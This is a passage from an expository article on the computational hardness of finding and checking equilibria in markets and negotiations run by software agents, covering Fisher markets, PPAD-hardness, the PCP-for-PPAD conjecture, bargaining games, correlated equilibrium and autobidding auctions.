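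*Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) raises the bound from 1/11 to 1/9. It also shows that the problem stays hard when all buyers have the same budget and every utility is linear up to a limit, as Ann's is. An instruction such as "buy at most 100 hours" is therefore enough to put a market of shopping agents outside the class that linear methods can solve.

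### Settling for half

All these results apply when every buyer must get her best bundle. A fast method exists if buyers accept less. Deligkas and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Garg and others about allocations that maximise Nash welfare, the product of the buyers' utilities. For a large family of utilities that includes SPLC, any such allocation has prices at which the market clears exactly and every buyer gets at least half of her best affordable utility.

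A short argument shows why. When budgets differ, weight the buyers by their budgets and maximise $\sum_i m_i \ln u_i(x_i)$. This is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Its solution comes with a price $p_j$ for each good such that

$$\frac{m_i}{u_i(x_i)}\, g_{ij} \le p_j,$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the utility buyer $i$ would get per extra unit of good $j$. (At a kink in the utility, $g_{ij}$ is some value between the slopes on either side.) The two sides are equal for any good she receives. Because her utility starts at zero and flattens out, this makes her bundle affordable. For any other affordable bundle $y_i$,

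$$u_i(y_i) \le u_i(x_i) + g_i \cdot (y_i - x_i) \le u_i(x_i) + \frac{u_i(x_i)}{m_i}\, p \cdot y_i \le 2u_i(x_i).$$

The first step holds because the utility is concave, the second follows from the price condition, and the third holds because $y_i$ costs at most $m_i$. So no bundle she can afford gives her more than twice the utility of the one she has.

With Ann's limit, the method gives prices of $37.50 for processor time and $75 for storage. Ben gets his best bundle, while Ann gets 96 of a possible 126 points and has $37.50 unspent. Since each gets much more than half of their best, the method might satisfy a platform that only wants to divide goods reasonably. But both prices are 25% below the exact equilibrium prices, which is a large error for a forecaster trying to predict them.

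### Building logic gates out of buyers

The hardness proofs reduce other PPAD-hard problems to markets. One such problem is to find values for the variables in a generalized circuit that are consistent with every gate at once. Each variable can take any value between 0 and 1. The circuit can contain loops, so a computer can't always work out each gate in turn, as it can in an ordinary circuit, where signals flow from inputs to outputs.

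If a gate subtracts its input from 1 and its output is connected to its own input, the value has to satisfy $x = 1 - x$, so it is 1/2. With thousands of gates in overlapping loops, there is no obvious place to start. But a solution always exists, because by Brouwer's theorem every continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point.

The gates can set a constant, copy, multiply by a constant, add, subtract, compare two numbers, or perform logical operations such as NOT. Each only has to be accurate to within an error $\varepsilon$. A comparison gate, for example, must output nearly 1 if its first input is smaller by more than $\varepsilon$ and nearly 0 if it is larger by more than $\varepsilon$. If the inputs are closer than that, any output will do.

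Pure-Circuit is a simpler problem that is also PPAD-complete. Its variables have only three possible values: 0, 1 and "undecided", written ⊥. It needs just three types of gate:

- NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the input is ⊥, the output can be anything.
- NAND outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 if at least one input is 0. Otherwise the output can be anything.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or 1 to both outputs. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

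Without PURIFY, the problem would be trivial, because setting every variable to ⊥ would satisfy all the NOT and NAND gates. Suppose a PURIFY gate takes $u$ and produces $v$ and $w$, and a NOT gate takes $v$ and produces $u$. If $u$ were 0, $v$ would be 0, and the NOT gate would make $u$ equal to 1. Starting from $u = 1$ leads to a similar contradiction, so $u$ must be ⊥. Then $v$ must also be ⊥, because otherwise the NOT gate would make $u$ either 0 or 1. Since PURIFY requires at least one of its outputs to be 0 or 1, $w$ must be 0 or 1.

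*Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* turns such a circuit into a market by introducing one good for each variable. A price near zero represents 0, a price above a higher threshold represents 1, and a price in between represents ⊥. The thresholds depend on the price of a reference good. One buyer with a budget of 1 wants only that good, and other buyers spend little on it, so its price stays close to 1.

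The effect of Ann's limit can then serve as a NOT gate, turning a high price for one good into a low price for another, and the reverse. In a simplified version, a buyer with $10 most wants half a unit of good $u$ and spends the rest of her money on good $v$, which nobody else wants. If $u$ costs $2 per unit, she spends $1 on it and $9 on $v$, so the price of $v$ is $9. If $u$ costs $18 per unit, she has only $1 left for $v$, so the price of $v$ is $1.

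The published construction uses two buyers for each NOT or NAND gate and two chains of NOT gates for PURIFY. The chains are tuned so that an in-between price leaves at most one chain's output undecided. Other buyers take fixed amounts of particular goods to bring the supplies to the required amounts. The 1/11 figure comes from the gates, which still work when each good clears only to within 1/11.

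*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) shows that the generalized circuit problem is PPAD-complete for every constant error $\varepsilon$ below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time from 1/6 upwards. Researchers already knew that it was hard below 1/10 and trivial from 1/2 upwards, where setting every value to 1/2 is a solution.

For an error of exactly 1/6, the new algorithm needs only four numbers: 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6. Every value between 0 and 1 is within 1/6 of one of them. The algorithm starts with every variable unresolved and goes through the gates repeatedly, updating each output as its inputs become clearer. No variable changes more than three times, so the algorithm soon stops.

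This threshold doesn't carry over to markets. The proofs turn circuits into markets, so a fast method for solving circuits doesn't provide one for solving markets. The threshold does limit what researchers can prove by starting from generalized circuits, which are easy to solve once the error reaches 1/6. Proving hardness at larger errors would require a different starting point, such as Pure-Circuit.

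### When a few gates may fail

A bundle error $\delta$ causes a different problem for these proofs. Suppose 1,000 buyers have $1 each, and each need only get 99% of the best utility she can afford. Every buyer can then waste a cent on goods that are worthless to her. If they all waste it on the same few goods, the prices of those goods may rise enough to break some gates. The wasted money is only $10 in total, so most gates should still work. A proof of hardness therefore has to start from a circuit that stays hard to solve even when a few gates fail.

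In 2016, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that such circuits exist. Their PCP-for-PPAD conjecture states that there are constants $\varepsilon > 0$ and $\delta > 0$ for which it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy, to within $\varepsilon$, all but a fraction $\delta$ of the gates in a generalized circuit. The conjecture is named after the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem, a result from the 1990s which implies that for some NP-hard problems, satisfying nearly all of the constraints is as hard as satisfying all of them.

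One hope for the conjecture was that it would settle how hard it is to approximate equilibria in two-player games. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, did this without the conjecture, by assuming an exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD instead. This left two objections to relying on the conjecture: it might be false, and even if it was true, the results based on it might be provable without it.

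Deligkas and colleagues answered the second objection for Fisher markets in a paper at STOC 2026, a theoretical computer science conference. They proved that if the conjecture holds, there is some constant $\delta > 0$ for which it is PPAD-hard to find an equilibrium where every buyer gets at least $1-\delta$ of her best utility. Conversely, they proved that the conjecture is true if this problem is PPAD-hard for some constant $\delta$ in a broad class of markets, which includes all those in their first proof.

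The hardness result holds without the conjecture in two cases: when the bundle error shrinks polynomially as the market grows, and when the bundle error is constant but buyers can't spend money on goods worth nothing to them. The second case supports the idea that wasted money is the main difficulty.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: a quasilinear reduction*, which claims to prove the conjecture. It was one of 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 families of problems, by the count in Xie (2026), *What the Machine Invented*. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos identify the result as the quasilinear-size version of the conjecture, which is stronger than the statement above. "Quasilinear" means that a problem of size $n$ becomes a circuit larger than $n$ by only a factor of some power of $\log n$. The small increase matters for precise lower bounds on running times, but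 any polynomial increase would be enough for PPAD-hardness. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos knew of no independent verification of the proof when they wrote.

If the proof is correct, the theorem of Deligkas and colleagues implies that there is a constant $\delta > 0$ such that, if P ≠ PPAD, no polynomial-time method can find, in every SPLC market, prices and bundles that give every buyer at least $1-\delta$ of her best utility. This would hold even if the method were also allowed a clearing error of any constant below 1/9. It would therefore rule out a fast method that gets arbitrarily close to best bundles in every such market, which one might have hoped for after the result on Nash welfare.

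The theorem gives no value for $\delta$. Nobody has proved hardness for a specific share of broken gates either, though Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that generalized circuits become easy when more than a fifth of the gates can fail. For markets, prices are easy to find with a bundle error of 1/2 and, if the conjecture holds, hard to find with some much smaller error. A platform that would accept 90% of the best utility for every buyer still doesn't know whether such prices are easy or hard to find.

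The hardness results for clearing errors below 1/9 don't depend on the conjecture when buyers get their best bundles. The results for a constant bundle error do depend on it, unless wasted spending is banned. Papers that appeared after the release still assume the conjecture, so their theorems remain conditional.

One of these papers concerns correlated equilibrium, which Roughgarden suggested as an easier target for prediction than Nash equilibrium. It is easier to compute in games that fit in a profit table, such as the one with 30 pricing rules, but an agent that divides a budget among many goods has far too many strategies to list. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) studies games where linear constraints describe each player's options. It shows that finding a correlated equilibrium short enough to write down is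 PPAD-hard when the permitted error is exponentially small. If the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds, the problem is also PPAD-hard for errors that shrink only polynomially.

### Markets for chances

Some goods, such as dormitory rooms or time slots on a shared machine, can't be divided. In 1979 Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed a market that sells chances of getting them. Each of $N$ buyers receives one unit of artificial money and uses it to buy probabilities of getting each of $N$ goods. Each buyer's probabilities add up to 1, and a lottery then gives everyone exactly one good.

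Suppose the best room costs 2, the second-best costs 1 and the worst is free. For 1, a buyer can have either the second-best room for certain or an even chance of the best room or the worst. If she values the best room at 1, the worst at 0 and the second-best at $a$, she takes the second-best room when $a$ is above 1/2 and the gamble when $a$ is below 1/2. A buyer who values every room at either 0 or 1 never faces this trade-off.

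*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the third value makes the market hard to solve. The table combines the paper's results with earlier ones it cites. With an error of $\varepsilon$, buyers may overspend by $\varepsilon$ and fall short of their best utility by $\varepsilon$, but every good is fully allocated.

| Values a buyer can give to goods | Error | Finding an equilibrium |
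|---|---|---|
| Two values, which can differ between buyers | None | Polynomial time |
| 0, $a$ or 1, with the same $a$ for everyone | A small constant divided by $N$ | PPAD-complete |
| 0, $a$ or 1, with the same $a$ for everyone | A small constant | PPAD-hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds |
| Four values, which can differ between buyers | Shrinks polynomially with $N$ | PPAD-hard |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | $1/e$, or about 0.37 | Polynomial time |

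The proof again uses prices to carry signals. Groups of buyers divide their money between a cheap good, which they value at $a$, and an expensive one, which they value at 1. If the price of the cheap good encodes a number $t$, each group spends about $3 - 2t$ on the expensive good, so this spending falls as $t$ rises, much as in the Fisher market's NOT gate.

An allocation system can compute exact prices quickly if agents report only which slots are acceptable, but it loses that guarantee if they can grade slots as ideal, acceptable or useless. The extra detail could still lead to better allocations, so a market designer has to weigh that benefit against the risk that nobody can find the prices.

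### Forecasting prices and checking them

These hardness results don't rule out finding prices in a particular market. The markets in the proofs encode circuits, using chains of goods linked by buyers whose limits and budgets fit together precisely. A market with few kinds of goods, or one where buyers mostly respond to higher prices by switching to alternatives, may be easy to solve. In other markets, a forecaster can still try a simple procedure that raises the price of any good in short supply and lowers the price of any good left over. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* mentions experiments by Jalota and others in which such a procedure reached equilibrium in Fisher markets with added constraints.

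The forecaster can also tell whether the attempt has succeeded. In an SPLC market, the forecaster can quickly decide from prices alone whether any allocation would complete an approximate equilibrium with best bundles. So even if a method isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium, its answer can be verified. This check shows only whether the prices are an equilibrium. The real market may have other equilibria, or its agents may never reach one, as happened in the double auctions of Struski and colleagues.

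An equilibrium is a useful certificate because it is quick to check. A platform could publish its prices and bundles, and a third party could confirm them without repeating the search. The third party would need only prices, quantities and budgets to measure the clearing error and check the budgets. To measure the bundle error, it would also need every buyer's utility function, which owners may not want to disclose.

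A language-model agent may not have a utility function to disclose. Order effects such as the first-proposal bias also make its past purchases a poor guide to what its owner values. The platform could ask each agent to report its owner's preferences and use the reports for the check, but the certificate could be wrong if the reports were wrong. Suppose Ann can in fact use all of the processor time, but her agent reports that she can use only half. At prices of $50 and $100, the check finds no error of either kind, even though Ann gets 102 points and could have got 132 with her $120.

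## Negotiation between a few agents: finding one equilibrium and checking them all

Buyers in a Fisher market respond only to prices, but when a few agents negotiate, each has to respond to what the others might do. The usual forecast is therefore a Nash equilibrium. A forecaster may need to find only one, but a platform or regulator is more likely to ask whether all the equilibria are acceptable, which can be much harder than finding one.

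### A bargaining game with seven equilibria

A supplier's agent and a buyer's agent can share a $10 gain if they make a deal. Each demands $3, $5 or $7 of it without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to $10 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise there is no deal and both get nothing. The table gives the supplier's payoff first.

| | Buyer demands $3 | Buyer demands $5 | Buyer demands $7 |
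|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier demands $3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Supplier demands $5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Supplier demands $7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This small game has seven Nash equilibria. The fractions are the probabilities of each demand.

| Supplier demands | Buyer demands | Average payoffs | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $7 | 3, 7 | 0% |
| $5 | $5 | 5, 5 | 0% |
| $7 | $3 | 7, 3 | 0% |
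| $3 (5/7) or $5 (2/7) | $5 (3/5) or $7 (2/5) | 3, 5 | 11.4% |
| $5 (3/5) or $7 (2/5) | $3 (5/7) or $5 (2/7) | 5, 3 | 11.4% |
| $3 (3/7) or $7 (4/7) | $3 (3/7) or $7 (4/7) | 3, 3 | 32.7% |
| $3 (3/7), $5 (6/35) or $7 (2/5) | $3 (3/7), $5 (6/35) or $7 (2/5) | 3, 3 | 29.7% |

Finding one equilibrium takes no effort. If both agents demand $5, neither can gain by changing its demand alone.

Suppose the platform considers an equilibrium bad if talks fail more than a quarter of the time. The sixth row shows that a bad equilibrium exists. Anyone can check that if the other agent demands $3 with probability 3/7 and $7 otherwise, demanding either $3 or $7 earns $3 on average, while demanding $5 earns only $2.14.

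If the platform's standard is that talks fail at most a third of the time in every equilibrium, the game passes. But the table proves this only if it lists every equilibrium. To confirm that it does, we have to check which of the 49 possible pairs of sets of demands, one set for each agent, support an equilibrium.

In larger games, the full list of equilibria can be too long to write out. Suppose two agents each name one of 30 delivery slots and earn $1 only if they name the same one. For every non-empty set of slots, there is an equilibrium in which both agents pick at random from that set, so the game has more than a billion equilibria.

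### Searching small samples of strategies

The method of searching small sets of strategies for an equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$ comes from Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, who showed in 2003 that a small random sample can stand in for a complicated strategy.

Let profits lie between 0 and 1, and let $(x^*, y^*)$ be an exact equilibrium of a game with $n$ strategies per player. Draw $k$ strategies at random from $x^*$ and $k$ from $y^*$, and let $x$ and $y$ be the frequencies in the two samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws strays from its expected value, any given strategy's profit changes by more than $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$ when the opponent switches to the sample. There are $2n$ strategies in total, so there is some chance that none of them changes by more than $\varepsilon/2$, provided that

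$$4n\,e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2} < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad k > \frac{2\ln(4n)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Every strategy in the samples was a best response in the exact equilibrium, so it still earns within $\varepsilon/2$ of the old maximum. No other strategy earns more than $\varepsilon/2$ above that maximum. The samples therefore form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. Since a suitable pair of samples exists, a program that tries every possible pair will find one in time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$.

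For the two firms with 30 pricing rules each and an error of 0.1, the formula gives $k = 958$. Each firm has about $10^{56}$ possible samples of that size but only a billion sets of rules, so the method is far slower than trying every set. It is faster only in very large games. With a million strategies per player, $k$ rises to just 3,041, and each player has about $10^{9{,}000}$ samples instead of $10^{301{,}000}$ sets, though both are far too many to search in practice.

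Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014), in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, point out that the search also covers more than one equilibrium. Every equilibrium has a sample close to it, with payoffs within $\varepsilon/2$ of the equilibrium's own. So if every $\varepsilon$-equilibrium that the search finds pays an agent at least $r + \varepsilon/2$, then every exact equilibrium pays that agent at least $r$. A failed test does not prove that some exact equilibrium pays less than $r$, because a low-paying approximate equilibrium may have no exact one near it.

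Rubinstein proved that no algorithm can improve much on this running time for small fixed errors if the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD is true. The hypothesis is that the path search that defines PPAD takes about $2^m$ steps in the worst case, where $m$ is the total length of the two programs that describe the network. Assuming only P ≠ PPAD would probably not be enough to prove this result, because if fixed-error equilibria were PPAD-hard to find, the sampling method would solve every problem in PPAD in far less than exponential time.

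Rubinstein's reduction turns a network of size $m$ into a two-player game with about $N = 2^{\sqrt{m}}$ strategies each. Then $m$ is about $(\log N)^2$, so a search that takes $2^m$ steps takes about $N^{\log N}$ in terms of the game's size. More precisely, there is some constant $\varepsilon$ for which the time is at least $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$, though the theorem doesn't give a useful value for it. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent is also nearly optimal as the error shrinks, if both this hypothesis and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture hold.

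### What fast methods guarantee

Polynomial-time methods have to settle for larger errors. A simple one from 2006, by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, guarantees an error of at most 1/2 in three steps:

1. Pick any strategy for the first player.
2. Find the second player's best response to it.
3. Find the first player's best response to that, and have the first player use this and the original strategy half the time each.

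The first player uses a best response half the time, so it can gain at most 1/2 by switching. The second player's strategy is a best response to what the first player does the other half of the time, so it can also gain at most 1/2.

By 2008 the guarantee had improved to 0.3393, and about fifteen years later it improved to 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095. The algorithm adjusts both players' strategies to reduce the larger of their two regrets until no small change helps, then mixes the resulting strategies with others to reduce the regret further. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof.

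In a symmetric game, swapping the players' strategies swaps their payoffs. For these games, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) achieves an error of 3/10 by solving at most 14 zero-sum games. As more zero-sum games are solved, the error approaches $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.293.

An error of 0.3 still allows outcomes that don't resemble an equilibrium. In the bargaining game, suppose the supplier demands $3 and the buyer demands $5. They leave $2 unclaimed, and either could take it by demanding more. But $2 is 0.286 of the $7 range of payoffs, so these demands would meet Li and Li's guarantee.

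The guarantees get worse with more players. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (2026) describes a standard technique that turns a method with error $\alpha$ into one with error $1/(2-\alpha)$ for a game with one more player. Starting from an error of 1/2 for two players, this gives 2/3 for three, 3/4 for four, and $1 - 1/m$ for $m$. As $m$ grows, the error approaches 1, which is no guarantee. Better methods exist for two and three players, but their errors also approach 1 when they are extended this way to more players.

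*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this deterioration is unavoidable if the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD holds. Then, for every fixed error below 1, even 0.99, there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time method can achieve that error. This remains true if the method only has to achieve it for a fixed share of the players, such as 1%.

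The proof converts a game G, whose approximate equilibria are hard to find, into a game H with many more players. Each player in H earns either 0 or 1, and the rules keep the average payoff close to 0 whatever the players do. But unless the players' choices yield an approximate equilibrium of G, every player could switch to a strategy that earns almost 1 on average. So even a very rough equilibrium of H yields a good approximate equilibrium of G. The number of players in H depends on the approximation errors but not on the number of strategies in G, which keeps the payoff table to a manageable size.

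For two agents, we don't know whether a polynomial-time method exists for finding an approximate equilibrium with an error between Rubinstein's small, unspecified value and 0.3095. This leaves the question open for a platform that wants an error of 0.1.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis after October 2026

The hypothesis for PPAD is modelled on an older one about 3SAT, the problem of setting $n$ true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that for some constant $c > 0$, no algorithm solves 3SAT in $2^{cn}$ steps. Under ETH, an algorithm could still improve on $2^n$, but its running time would remain exponential in $n$.

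On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes ETH. Their models had reached the result independently on the same day, 16 October, according to Geekweek Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, and both companies checked their proofs in Lean. The formal version of OpenAI's proof has a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. The algorithms count all the solutions of a 3SAT problem in time

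$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

As $n$ grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$, which contradicts ETH. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With a million variables and logarithms to base 2, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is still 0.97, and the hidden constant makes it larger. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best known methods for general 3SAT only at about $2^{8.6 \text{ billion}}$ variables, so it doesn't help anyone solve a real negotiation faster.

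The new algorithms also speed up PPAD problems slightly, because a short formula can state that a given point is the end of a path. However, the original hypothesis for PPAD is that the search takes $2^{\tilde\Omega(m)}$ time, where the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than $m$ by a factor of some power of $\log m$. Deng and colleagues explain that the new algorithms save no more than that, so they don't contradict the hypothesis. A stricter version without this allowance would now be false. The hypothesis also has some independent support, because finding an end provably takes exponentially many runs if a searcher can run the two programs but not inspect their code.

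In 2014, Braverman and colleagues studied the problem of finding an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium whose total payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best equilibrium's. They proved, assuming ETH itself, that the sampling method is close to the fastest possible for some constant $\varepsilon$.

The reduction turns a 3SAT problem with $n$ variables into a game with about $N = 2^{\sqrt{n}}$ strategies. Each strategy assigns values to a group of roughly $\sqrt{n}$ variables. As in the birthday paradox, two random groups of that size usually have some condition in common, so conflicts between the agents' assignments can be detected. If all the conditions can hold at once, the game has an equilibrium with the maximum payoff; otherwise, every approximate equilibrium has a much lower payoff.

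ETH is false, but most of the conclusion still holds under a weaker assumption. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they prove is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3SAT in $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ steps for any constant $\delta > 0$. The new algorithms are much slower than that, but a polynomial-time method for finding good equilibria would solve 3SAT in about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, which the hypothesis rules out.

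The weaker hypothesis also rules out methods that take more than polynomial time but are clearly faster than sampling. Since $\log N$ is about $\sqrt{n}$, a method that took $N^{(\log N)^{1-\delta}} = 2^{(\log N)^{2-\delta}}$ steps would solve 3SAT in about $2^{n^{1-\delta/2}}$ steps, contradicting the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The refutation of ETH therefore weakens the 2014 bound only slightly, although the bound now depends on a different unproved assumption.

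### Is there a bad equilibrium?

Exact questions about bad equilibria are hard, assuming only that P ≠ NP. Gilboa and Zemel's result about equilibria that give both agents a payoff of at least $r$ was the first of many such results. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) used a single reduction to prove hardness for a range of other properties, even in symmetric two-player games.

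In their game, each player can name part of a logical formula or choose a default strategy. Both players choosing the default is always an equilibrium. Any other equilibrium corresponds to a way to satisfy the formula and has a higher payoff. So it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a second equilibrium, whether some equilibrium has a total payoff above a given level, or whether an agent ever uses a particular strategy in equilibrium. Counting equilibria is harder still, because it amounts to counting the formula's solutions.

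A forecaster who finds the default equilibrium may therefore have no feasible way to tell whether it is the only one. As in the pricing game, a general method of giving short proofs that no other equilibrium exists would require NP = coNP.

If the agents never randomise, two-player games are easy to check because a program can go through every cell of the payoff table. When many agents interact, the full table can be too large to write down, so the game needs a more compact description. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) shows that, for games described this way, deciding whether an equilibrium without randomisation exists is NP-complete. If the equilibrium must also withstand groups of agents who deviate together, the problem falls in a class believed to be harder than NP, because checking a proposed answer means ruling out every joint deviation.

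### Negotiations that go on for many rounds

Real negotiations often last many rounds, and a platform may care about what happens along the way. Software engineers use model checking to test whether every possible run of a system meets a requirement. Michael Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez and colleagues developed rational verification, which checks only the runs that result when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

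Suppose the two bargaining agents meet every day, and each aims to get $7 on infinitely many days. If they take turns demanding $7 and $3, both reach their goals, so this is an equilibrium. Both demanding $7 every day is also an equilibrium. They never make a deal, but neither could ever get $7 by changing its strategy alone. The requirement "the agents eventually make a deal" therefore holds in some equilibria but not in all.

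Engineers can write such goals and requirements in linear temporal logic, which has operators for ideas such as "always" and "eventually". Deciding whether a requirement holds in some equilibrium is then 2EXPTIME-complete, and so is deciding whether it holds in all of them. The worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the size $n$ of the input, roughly like $2^{2^n}$. This growth has been proved without assuming P ≠ NP or any other unproved conjecture. Gutierrez and colleagues also found that if goals and requirements follow a simpler pattern, such as "if requests keep arriving, replies keep coming", the problem needs only polynomial space, and in some settings polynomial time.

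Two free tools implement these ideas. EVE takes each agent's possible moves and goal, and checks whether a requirement holds in some or all equilibria. It covers only strategies without randomisation. PRISM-games allows for chance events and randomised strategies. It can compute an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, up to a small numerical error, but this doesn't show that the other equilibria are acceptable.

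Neither tool requires a description of how an agent makes decisions, which is an advantage with language models because their workings are hard to describe. But both require an exact statement of each agent's goals, and the number of situations to analyze can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

### What an auditor has to ask

An auditor may have no description of the game, only black-box access to payoffs, which means she can propose an outcome and see what each agent would earn from it. The bounds on how many questions she must ask, like those on how much players must tell one another, don't depend on any unproved assumption.

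Suppose she wants to certify that no equilibrium pays both agents the maximum. She has to check every cell of the payoff table, because any unchecked cell might pay both the maximum, which would make it an equilibrium. This is easy for two firms with 30 pricing rules each, since their table has 900 cells. But if two agents each submit a contract offer with 20 yes-or-no terms, each has about a million strategies, and the table has about 1.1 trillion cells. Random checks don't help much, since she would have to check a large share of the table to have a good chance of finding a single cell that pays both the maximum.

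The number of payoff queries needed to find even one approximate equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Rubinstein proved a lower bound of $2^{\Omega(n)}$ queries for $n$ players with a fixed number of options each and some constant error. The bound still holds if the auditor accepts an outcome in which a small share of agents could gain a lot by switching options.

Asking the agents' owners for information doesn't avoid the problem, because the exponential lower bounds on communication apply to the owners. Deng and colleagues note that Babichenko and Rubinstein's bound for approximate equilibria holds even if each agent has only two options, the owners can use randomised methods, and a small share of agents can be left dissatisfied.

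These limits apply to games with no known structure. An auditor who can read the agents' code, or who knows that payoffs depend on prices in a simple way, may need to ask far fewer questions.

### Correlated equilibrium as an easier target

A correlated equilibrium allows a shared signal to coordinate the agents. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the signal recommends strategy $i$ to the first agent and $j$ to the second. Each agent sees only its own recommendation. The first agent has no reason to disobey if, for every recommended strategy $i$ and every alternative $k$,

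$$\sum_j p_{ij}\,A(i,j) \ge \sum_j p_{ij}\,A(k,j).$$

The second agent's condition has the same form, with its own payoffs $B$. All the conditions are linear in $p$, so together with $p_{ij} \ge 0$ and $\sum_{ij} p_{ij} = 1$ they form a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. For two firms with 30 rules each, the program has 900 unknowns and 1,740 conditions on deviations.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing its recommendation. The first agent's condition becomes

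$$\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,A(i,j) \ge \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,A(k,j) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

which leaves only 60 conditions on deviations in the pricing game. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of days on which the agents used rules $i$ and $j$, this says exactly that neither agent has positive regret. An auditor can therefore test a trading log for coarse correlated equilibrium without knowing whether the agents ever received a signal.

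A linear program can also find the correlated equilibrium that maximizes or minimizes any average, such as average total profit or the chance of no deal. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the agents' recommendations are independent. So if the worst correlated equilibrium is acceptable, every Nash equilibrium is too.

In the bargaining game, the worst correlated equilibrium has a 40% chance of no deal. The signal recommends demands of $3 and $7 with probability 30%, $7 and $3 with probability 30%, and $7 from both agents with probability 40%. Linear programs come with short proofs that their answers are optimal. The proof here is that either agent can guarantee itself $3 by demanding $3, so together they earn at least $6 on average in any equilibrium. A deal is worth at most $10, so they must make one at least 60% of the time.

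This certifies that all seven Nash equilibria meet a standard of 40% without listing any of them, but it can't certify the platform's standard of one-third, which all seven also meet. When the linear program finds a bad outcome, the platform has to work out whether any Nash equilibrium is that bad, or whether its agents could coordinate on the correlated equilibrium.

The linear program also becomes too large when there are many agents. Ten agents with 30 rules each have about $6 \times 10^{14}$ possible outcomes, and the program needs an unknown for each one. In 2008 Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed how to find one correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, as long as each agent has a manageable number of strategies and expected payoffs are easy to compute. But finding the best or worst correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in many such games, so a platform that wants to check them all has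 no known efficient way to do it in those games.

An equilibrium can be hard to find even with two agents if each has a vast range of strategies. Anagnostides and colleagues also consider games where each agent chooses $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, as when setting the terms of a long contract. The first agent wants its numbers $x$ to match the second agent's numbers $y$, while the second wants $y$ to match $f(x)$ for some function $f$. In a Nash equilibrium, $x = y = f(x)$, so finding one means finding a fixed point of $f$. With a signal, the agents could avoid this by moving among several points. Anagnostides and colleagues prevent that by running copies of $f$ at several different speeds at once, and prove that at least one of the points must then be almost fixed.

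Finding a correlated equilibrium short enough to write down in these games is therefore PPAD-hard, even with an error that shrinks only polynomially in $d$. In the worst case, an auditor with black-box access would need at least $2^{\Omega(d/\log d)}$ payoff queries to find one, whether or not P = PPAD.

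## Automated bidding in advertising auctions

When someone opens a web page or searches for a product, software agents bid for the chance to show an ad. An advertiser may enter thousands of these auctions a day, so it usually gives a goal, such as a daily budget or a maximum average cost per sale, to an agent called an autobidder, which chooses the bids. Advertising auctions are among the largest established markets run by agents. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) puts worldwide spending on advertising of all kinds at more than $1 trillion in 2024.

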